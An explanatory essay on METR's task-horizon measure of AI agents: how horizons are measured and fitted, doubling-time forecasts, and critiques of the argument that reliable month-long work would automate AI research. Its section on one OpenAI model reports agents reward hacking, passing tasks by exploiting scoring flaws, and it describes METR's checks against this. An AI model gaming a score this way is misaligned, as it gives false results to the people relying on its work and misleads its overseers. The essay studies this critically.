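# Reliability on month-long tasks and the automation of AI research

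## The claim and the terms it uses

AI research is the work of making better AI systems, and the companies that do much of it now give a growing share of it to those systems. Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. How much more they will hand over matters because this research produces the next generation of AI, which may in turn do more of the research.

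One influential view holds that today's AI systems have most of the skills needed for AI research, and that the main obstacle to automating it is their inability to complete a project of several weeks without going wrong somewhere. On this view, once systems can do this, AI research would become self-sustaining, meaning that each generation of systems would speed up the development of the next enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human input.

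The systems in question are agents, which are AI models run in a loop with tools. A model by itself produces text in reply to text. In an agent, the model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command, for as many steps as the goal takes.

### A month of research

In a hypothetical but ordinary project, a researcher at an AI company tests her suspicion that a language model would learn more from the same amount of computing if its training data went from easy documents to hard ones. The work takes her a month, or about 167 working hours.

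She spends the first 25 hours reading earlier work, choosing a baseline to beat and deciding what result would count as success. She spends the next 35 writing a program that scores millions of documents for difficulty, another that feeds them to the model in order, and a set of tests for the finished models. Launching and watching the training runs, on small models of several sizes, with and without the new ordering, takes 30 hours. Debugging takes another 35. One run fails halfway because of a fault in the computing cluster. Another shows a gain that looks too good, and she finds that her scoring program has let some of the test questions into the training data, so she has to repeat every run that used it. She spends 25 hours on analysis, because a small gain may be luck and may vanish in larger models. In the last 17 hours, she writes up the result and recommends whether the company should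 use the ordering in its next big training run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts such work into six phases, borrowed from the research institute Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The data-ordering project passes through all six. OpenAI adds that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process, and the leaked test questions are one such failure. The slip took minutes, but if the researcher had missed it, a month of otherwise competent work would have ended in a false recommendation.

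### Horizon and reliability

Researchers usually state the size of a task in human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent may well finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

The main measure in this debate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on software and research tasks, gave agents the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time the tasks took people. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its fitted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds at roughly half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and its success rate is higher on shorter tasks and lower on longer ones. The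 doubling time is how long the best horizon among leading models takes to double, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

They also chose a month as the task length to watch, for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would surpass humans at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn a job as a person does. Their own forecast, they noted, covers only software tasks, a much narrower range than Ngo had in mind. They counted a month as 167 working hours because people do not work around the clock.

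Reliability here means the probability that an agent finishes a task of a given length correctly without human help. It depends on the length of the task as well as the agent, so the same agent may be nearly perfect at ten-minute tasks and hopeless at week-long ones. It also depends heavily on error recovery and messiness. Error recovery means that the agent notices and repairs its own mistake before it ruins the result, as the researcher did with her scoring program. Messiness means the unclear goals, slow feedback and dependence on other people that are found in real work but that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to leave out.

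### The argument

With these terms the view comes out as an argument in five steps.

1. AI research consists of projects that take weeks to months.
2. Agents can already do many of the shorter tasks within such a project.
3. What they lack is the ability to finish the whole without derailing.
4. The length of task they can finish is growing on a steady trend, which will reach a month on a foreseeable date.
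5. From then on a company can run as many AI researchers as its computers allow. Compute, meaning computing power, replaces human labour as the main limit on research; better systems speed up the making of still better ones, and the loop closes.

For the second step, Anthropic offers a test that it repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while keeping the results correct. The best Claude model averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In the data-ordering project, this kind of work would include speeding up the scoring program once someone had decided what it should score.

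The third step draws on a contrast from late 2024 between AI agents and human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven demanding research-engineering tasks. The agents did better than the experts when given two hours, but with more time they levelled off while the experts kept improving. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of horizons since 2019 to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, but they also list logical reasoning and tool use, so skill plays a part too.

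The fourth step is to calculate a date from the doubling time. The newsletter Understanding AI put month-long tasks in 2028, assuming a doubling every six or seven months. Faster doubling would make that date earlier.

### Three thresholds

To say that an agent "can do month-long tasks" may mean three quite different things.

Being able to do month-long tasks may mean succeeding at half of them. An agent given twenty projects like the data-ordering one, each with complete instructions and a way to check the answer, would get ten right, and someone would still have to find out which ten. This is what a 50% horizon of one month describes, and METR's trend projects when agents will reach it.

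It may mean success at nearly all of them, or at least nineteen of the twenty. METR (2026), in a note on common misreadings of its measure, points out that some tasks, where reliability is critical and the output is hard to verify, are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The recommendation at the end of the data-ordering project is plausibly one of these. A wrong recommendation could spoil a very expensive training run, and checking it properly means redoing much of the month's work.

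Or it may mean working for a month unsupervised on whatever comes up. Nobody writes out the project, and the agent has only access to the company's systems and a standing instruction to improve the training data. It has to come up with the ordering idea itself, get computing time from a colleague who also wants it, notice that another team has changed the cluster's software, and drop the project in the second week if the first results are hopeless. In this sense, a month is how long the agent works rather than the size of a task. METR states explicitly in its note that a horizon is not the length of time an AI can work independently. The tasks behind the measure are all self-contained and none includes an exchange with a person over several turns, whereas most months-long human work involves collaboration. According to METR, its tasks do not determine whether an agent with a three-year horizon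 could manage a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with no manager at all.

### Who holds the view

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, set out nearly the whole argument in 2025, the week METR published its trend. He wrote that the crucial threshold is AI that can do AI research. He expects progress to continue or accelerate if the field reaches that threshold by about 2030, and to slow otherwise. He argued that clever models had automated so little because real jobs consist of ill-defined work that takes days or weeks and is shared with other people. If every human researcher had ten "digital engineers" that could complete multi-week projects, he wrote, the field's productivity could more than double, which might be enough to start the feedback loop even with people still managing the work. Later, he expects agents to become reliable enough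 to act indefinitely, because an AI that can do multi-month tasks would seem to have every skill that multi-year tasks require.

Todd thought it more likely than not that the trend would last until 2028. The objection that worried him most was that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, may work well for one-hour tasks but badly for long, messy ones, because good rewards for those are hard to construct. AI systems would then become extremely capable assistants but not autonomous workers.

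Anthropic's statement of June 2026 carries weight because the company can observe the process from inside. Anthropic writes that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks". The main text refers to tasks that models "can reliably complete", but a footnote explains that the underlying measure is 50% reliability, so a reader who skips it may mistake the lowest threshold for a much higher one. Anthropic also departs from the third step. It reports that Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that a large gap remains in the judgement needed to choose goals, decide which results to trust and see when an approach is a dead end. It argues that research would speed up even if people had to keep supplying the direction, because most progress in AI is incremental and comes from scaling something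 up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The closed loop, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, is a further stage in which a system designs and develops its own successor, and the pace depends on the supply of compute and gains in efficiency. Anthropic says that this stage has not arrived and is not inevitable.

OpenAI has set dates for this view. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted on a livestream reported by The Information that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is modest, and a November update to OpenAI's *Research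 acceleration* still put unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours at 35%. The goal for 2028 is an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision. Pachocki's longer-term ambition, as Heaven (2026) describes it in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, is for systems that work indefinitely and coherently, as people do, and amount to a whole research lab in a data centre.

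### Newman's objection

The best-known early dissent came from Steve Newman, a software engineer and essayist, in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Newman admired METR's study but objected to readers who took it as confirmation that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years. By AGI he meant AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote ones. He thought the study offered little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

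His first reason is the choice of tasks. They come from software engineering and neighbouring fields, where models are strongest, and in other fields models may be improving more slowly as well as further behind. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second, the human completion times come from people new to the code. When METR asked outside contractors to repeat jobs that its own engineers had done at work, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a "50-minute task" might take someone who knows the code 3 to 10 minutes. Third, a tool that completes half the tasks people assign it complements engineers rather than replacing them.

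Newman roughly estimated the combined effect of the last two points. Horizons at 80% success are about five times shorter than at 50%, and he took ten as a middling value for the newcomers' handicap. Together these give a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings, which would take 40 months at seven months per doubling. After also allowing for messy work and other occupations, he estimated that AI would take ten years or more to reach human level across a broad range of tasks. He had planned to conclude by ruling out AGI within five years, but he left the question open because METR's preliminary results for two new OpenAI models had just come in above the trend.

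On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, readers contested the arithmetic. One argued that the newcomers' handicap should shrink as tasks grow, so a month-long job might take an outsider two months, perhaps six in a tricky field, but hardly eighteen. That would add about one doubling to the forecast. Newman agreed that the handicap should shrink but was unsure how to apply this. Another reader thought his wording was too kind to the agents, because people can't give an agent only the half of the tasks it will get right if each task is a coin toss. Readers also disagreed about what a month-long horizon would look like. Some pictured an agent that could do the work of a smart intern's first month, which would be strong evidence that AGI was near. Others pictured a programming savant who needs a perfect specification and can barely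 talk to colleagues.

Newman criticized the inference from METR's trend to general automation. The five-step argument makes a narrower inference, to the automation of AI research, much of which resembles the software work that METR tested. His points about tidy tasks, newcomers' timings and half-successful tools still apply to it. In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam made a similar case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures Newman didn't have from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their agents finish.

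## How a task horizon is measured

Newman objected to the choice of tasks, how people were timed and the 50% success rate. These are all parts of the measurement procedure, which starts with building the tasks and ends with reading a horizon off a fitted curve.

### Tasks and people

Each task comes with written instructions, a computer to work on and a program that scores the result. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a one-minute task, which is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation. A task of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion from examples. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster on a graphics processor.

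A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR keeps its current results, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The data-ordering project also depended on knowledge of earlier work, since the researcher could recognize the leaked test questions only by knowing how she had built the scoring program.

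METR then pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They also earn extra for speed or success, according to the emptysqua.re blog's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They fail if they give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time after eight hours.

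The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took on successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average.

For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer succeeded, which left an average of three or four usable times for each of these tasks. The researchers had to estimate the times for another 21 tasks themselves.

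Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some human times too short, because the slowest people are the most likely to give up or hit the time limit. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long because, as Newman also says, the people it hires are new to the work.

### Running the agent

To test a model, METR first connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of commands and replies. METR chooses the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model with its scaffold on each task in the main set several times, starting fresh each time. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task; METR now makes six, or roughly a thousand per model.

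METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at human performance. For the eight-hour research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. A run that gets most of the way to the pass mark counts as a failure, the same as one that makes no progress.

METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. Including restarts and repairs, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

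### Fitting the curve

The results form a cloud of points, one for each task, with the human time on one axis and the agent's success rate on the other. METR draws a logistic curve through them. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. In the formula that Kwa and colleagues use, the probability p that an agent succeeds at a task is

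p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and p is one half, whatever the value of β. The probability of success is 80% when (t/h)^β is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, doubling the length always reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

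Suppose that an agent makes six attempts at each of five tasks, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Observed success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 6 | 100% | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 67% | 79% |
| 64 minutes | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 2 | 33% | 21% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 0 | 0% | 6% |

Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make these results most probable, which here are 64 minutes and about 0.97. The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 64 divided by 4^(1/0.97), or about 15 minutes. The agent's success rate on the 16-minute task was only 67%, but the 80% horizon is calculated from the whole curve, which depends on the long tasks as much as the short ones.

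In real data from 2025, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The ratio can be much larger. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's announcement of a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. That ratio of nearly eleven implies a β of about 0.58, a much flatter curve.

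Many tasks belong to families of close variants. In the real fit, unlike the example, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so nine variants together count as much as three unrelated tasks. To estimate how much chance might have affected the result, METR repeats the calculation 10,000 times on data redrawn at random, first from the families, then from the tasks in each family, then from the runs of each task. The confidence interval is the range that contains 95% of the results.

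### Three sets of tasks

METR has used three sets of tasks so far. The first, for the 2025 paper, had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and were mainly used to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks ranging from one minute to 30 hours, and the other seven made up RE-Bench. On this set, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that most of the tasks used to measure these first horizons took people eight hours or less.

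In January 2026, METR replaced this set with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

Changing the tasks changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. METR had also moved its tests to different software, but that made little difference. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. METR's explanation is that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so a horizon measured on the new set is a slightly different quantity. A horizon always depends on the tasks as well as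 the agent, so comparing horizons from different task sets can mislead, even when both come from METR.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced the third set of tasks on 20 November 2026, presenting METR's evaluations of public models on capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The set adds tasks that should take people far longer than any in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. It also adds more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. The new set extends the scale to longer tasks, but the human times for the very long ones are estimates, so how long they really take remains uncertain.

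### The horizons of some models

The table gives 50% horizons from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to models of 2026.

| Model | Company | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
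| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | about a working week | none reported |

The first five rows are from the table METR published with Time Horizon 1.1. They are slightly out of date, because in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the regularization of its fit (a penalty on extreme values), which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The Opus 4.6 value is from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the Mythos Preview value is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

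The last row belongs to the November update and is much less precise. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is roughly 40 hours, about a quarter of METR's month. This value is second-hand and has no interval, so it is best taken as a rough indication of where the best models stand, though it does fit the order of the earlier rows.

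When METR last updated its results page in spring 2026, the page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR asks readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why the top of the scale is uncertain

The intervals in the table widen sharply towards the bottom. To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs some tasks that the agent mostly solves and some that it mostly fails, and the best models now mostly fail very few of METR's tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only five take people 16 hours or longer. Metavert quotes METR describing the result for Mythos Preview as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

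In the invented example, suppose that a stronger agent attempts each of the same five tasks six times. It succeeds in every run of the three shortest tasks, five runs of the four-hour task and four runs of the 17-hour task. Its success rate never drops to 50%, so the horizon has to be estimated by extending the curve beyond the longest task, which gives about 27 hours. Changing one of the 30 runs, from a failure to a success on the 17-hour task, would almost triple the horizon to nearly 80 hours.

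METR's own estimates are less fragile because it has far more tasks, but a single task can still change them substantially. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, the published figure at the time, to 8 or 20. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

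For Opus 4.5, adding long tasks made the horizon estimate more precise. On the first task set, the interval ran up to 21 hours, more than four times the central estimate. METR said at the time that, from its experience with the model, it would be surprised by a horizon of 20 hours or more. After the number of long tasks doubled, the central estimate rose a little and the top of the interval fell to 12 hours, so METR's judgement had been a better guide than the first upper limit.

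The evidence for human times is also weakest for long tasks. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. In the first task set, it had measured six of the 14 long tasks, so the share with measured times fell as the set grew.

Cost is one reason. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If half of such attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks of 2025, getting three usable times for one task would cost about $48,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, because many would have to leave their jobs for several weeks to take part. Nobody could finish a month-long task within an eight-hour limit on attempts.

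Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because all the models are tested on the same tasks, and a set that is too easy or too hard shifts their horizons in the same direction. This reasoning applies less to the newest models, because the shortage of hard tasks affects only them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June 2026, METR reported that it could not give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of reward hacking. The horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the agent had cheated.

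METR can count a run that passes by cheating as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. Counting such runs as failures gives the lowest horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The gap is wide because the fit at the top of the scale depends on a few long tasks, and rescoring a handful of runs on those tasks can move the curve a long way, as in the invented example.

The choice determines whether the same runs place GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon above the 167 hours that METR counts as a month or far below it. A horizon of 11 hours is less than a day and a half of work, 71 hours is nearly two weeks, and 270 hours is well over a month.

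A cheating run is a failure for someone who needs the work done. If an agent running the data-ordering project had let the test questions leak into the training data because that raised the score, the company would have had a false result and possibly no warning. The 11-hour figure therefore comes closest to reliability as defined here. It may still understate what the model can do, since an agent that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out. The highest figure is hard to defend as a measure of either reliability or skill, because it includes full credit for work the agent didn't do.

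METR had repaired or dropped some tasks that were easy to reward-hack before it released Time Horizon 1.1 five months earlier. Those changes evidently weren't enough to keep this model from reward-hacking.

### Errors in the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, published in the magazine Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic, which METR concedes. He also says the human times, the other half of the measurement, come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that METR has been less open about this.

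With only three or four usable times per task, one unusually fast or slow person can noticeably change a task's human time. The effect on the results depends on the kind of error. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would also double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Random errors in single tasks partly cancel out across a large set. An error that grew with task length would be worse, because it would stretch the upper end of the scale and make progress look faster than it was.

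METR's standard method treats the time a human takes on each task as exact. A reanalysis in November 2026 included the uncertainty in those times in the fit. This changed the horizons by a factor of about two and the doubling times by less than 10%.

Witkin's objection therefore casts doubt on the level of the horizons, but much less on the trend. A model with a stated horizon of ten hours might have a true horizon of five or twenty, even before allowing for the small number of long tasks. But an error of a factor of two moves the date at which agents reach a month by only one doubling time. The reanalysis does not address Witkin's complaint about realism, since better timing would not make the tasks more like real work.

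### What a horizon does not mean

METR's results page lists misreadings of the task horizon, including confusing it with the time an agent can work alone. The page also addresses the question Newman's readers raised, which is whether an agent has a 50% chance on every task at its horizon or always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR says the truth is in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around METR's first measurement of GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in every run of about a third of the tasks, failed in every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with some of the tasks it fails, but not with a large share of them.

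METR also accepts much of Newman's case. It writes that an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job. The reasons it gives are that its human times come from newcomers and that most jobs are messier than its tasks.

METR does not publish horizons for very high success rates such as 99%. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, for which good human times are hard to get. A few faulty tasks would also badly distort the result, because a nearly perfect agent has so few real failures that each spurious one counts heavily. METR expects these horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons do, but it has not measured them.

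Horizons also depend on the subject matter of the tasks. When METR estimated horizons in fields beyond software, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In a month of AI research, a horizon measured on software tasks applies more directly to building and debugging than to deciding what to build.

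## Projecting the doubling trend to month-long tasks

No agent has a credible measured horizon of a month, so every date for month-long work comes from extending a trend. The calculation needs the best horizon today, the target horizon and the doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of times the present horizon has to double. A 40-hour horizon reaches 80 hours after one doubling and 160 after two, so METR's month of 167 hours is just over two doublings away. At seven months per doubling, that takes a little over 14 months.

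The table below starts from Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, and from the best models of autumn 2026. Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a reported 50% horizon of one working week, or about 40 hours. Nobody seems to have published a measured 80% horizon for it, but Naam's figures imply about 9 hours for OpenAI's models that autumn. He uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A gain of about five points on the index has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

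The projections use a doubling time of seven months, from METR's 2025 paper, and one of 3.6 months, which The Information reported from METR's November 2026 update. The target task lengths are one month and a working year of 2,000 hours. The results are arithmetic, not published forecasts. They are given in months from the model's release.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings needed | Months, if each takes 7 | Months, if each takes 3.6 |
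|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% (Mythos Preview) | 167 hours | 3.4 | 24 | 12 |
| 16 hours at 50% (Mythos Preview) | 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 49 | 25 |
| 4 hours at 80% (Mythos Preview) | 167 hours | 5.4 | 38 | 19 |
| 4 hours at 80% (Mythos Preview) | 2,000 hours | 9.0 | 63 | 32 |
| 40 hours at 50% (GPT-6 Astra) | 167 hours | 2.1 | 14 | 7 |
| 40 hours at 50% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 40 | 20 |
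| 9 hours at 80% (autumn 2026, estimated) | 167 hours | 4.2 | 29 | 15 |
| 9 hours at 80% (autumn 2026, estimated) | 2,000 hours | 7.8 | 55 | 28 |

Projecting from September 2026, the 50% horizon reaches a month in April 2027 with fast doublings and in November 2027 with slow ones. The 80% horizon reaches a month in December 2027 with fast doublings and in February 2029 with slow ones. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore delays the date about as much as halving the doubling speed.

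The starting values are also uncertain. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were three hours rather than four, a month would be 5.8 doublings away instead of 5.4, which adds 1.5 to 3 months. The confidence interval for its 50% horizon, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or ten months at the fast rate and 19 at the slow one. Kwa and colleagues argued that such errors matter little over a long enough period. They wrote that even if their horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would produce agents that can do many days-long or weeks-long software tasks within a decade. That is true, but a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, enough to decide whether the forecast for month-long work is 2027 or 2029.

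### Why published doubling times differ

Published estimates of the doubling time range from about 70 to about 207 days, all based on the same few years of AI progress. SWE-bench Verified, listed in the table, is a widely used benchmark of repairs to open-source software.

| Period | Tasks | Success level | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | METR's first set | 50% | 207 days (166 to 240) | Kwa and colleagues |
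| 2019 to early 2025 | METR's first set | 80% | 204 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| Models of 2024 | METR's first set | 50% | 143 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | 50% | about 70 days | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2019 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 50% | 196 days | METR (2026) |
| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 50% | 131 days | METR |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 50% | 89 days | METR |

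Most of the spread comes from the choice of start year. On the same tasks, moving the start of the fit from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 89, because horizons grew faster in the later years. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. But a late start year leaves only a handful of models in the fit, so one unusually strong model at the end can change the slope. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3, the newest model in their data, lay above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They took this as a sign that growth might have sped up in 2024, but kept the longer series for their headline estimate.

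The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The two models' time horizons imply a doubling every 6.2 months on METR's first task set and every 4.9 months on Time Horizon 1.1. The models and dates are the same, so the change of tasks alone accounts for the difference. METR calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It also did not remeasure the pre-2023 models, so its full series since 2019 combines old measurements with new ones.

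The doubling time of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified is probably due partly to how that benchmark estimates human time. Its annotators judged how long each repair would take an engineer who knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this understates the time an outsider would need, especially for the easy repairs. If so, the gap in estimated time between easy and hard repairs is too wide, and the same improvement in a model counts as more doublings.

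In the 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate. It is less clear whether they still do, because Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is nearly eleven times its 80% horizon.

Results since then favour the faster estimates. GPT-6 Astra came about 17 months after o3, which dates from April 2025. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, a doubling every 207 days would have led to a horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, and a doubling every 3.6 months to about 48 hours. Astra's reported horizon of a working week is close to the second figure and four times the first. This comparison joins different task sets and uses a rough figure for Astra, but it would have to be off by a factor of four to fit the seven-month trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a similar doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025 alone, followed by a big but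 unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026.

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Most of the 50% dates in the table above are earlier than mid-2028.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a forecast on 14 January 2026 that quickly went out of date. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she predicted 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

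Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had since been released, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She considered that estimate too uncertain to take literally and relied more on the task results behind it. METR had 19 software tasks in its set that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

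The working week reported in November is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. She gave too much weight to the long-run trend in January and may have given too much to one strong model in March, although the year was not over and the best unreleased models may be ahead of the public ones.

In the same essay Cotra doubts that time horizons stay meaningful beyond a few weeks. Several people can't split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on everything before it, but they can divide a month-long software project into parts and finish it sooner than one person would. She suspects that most projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents handing out the work and others doing it.

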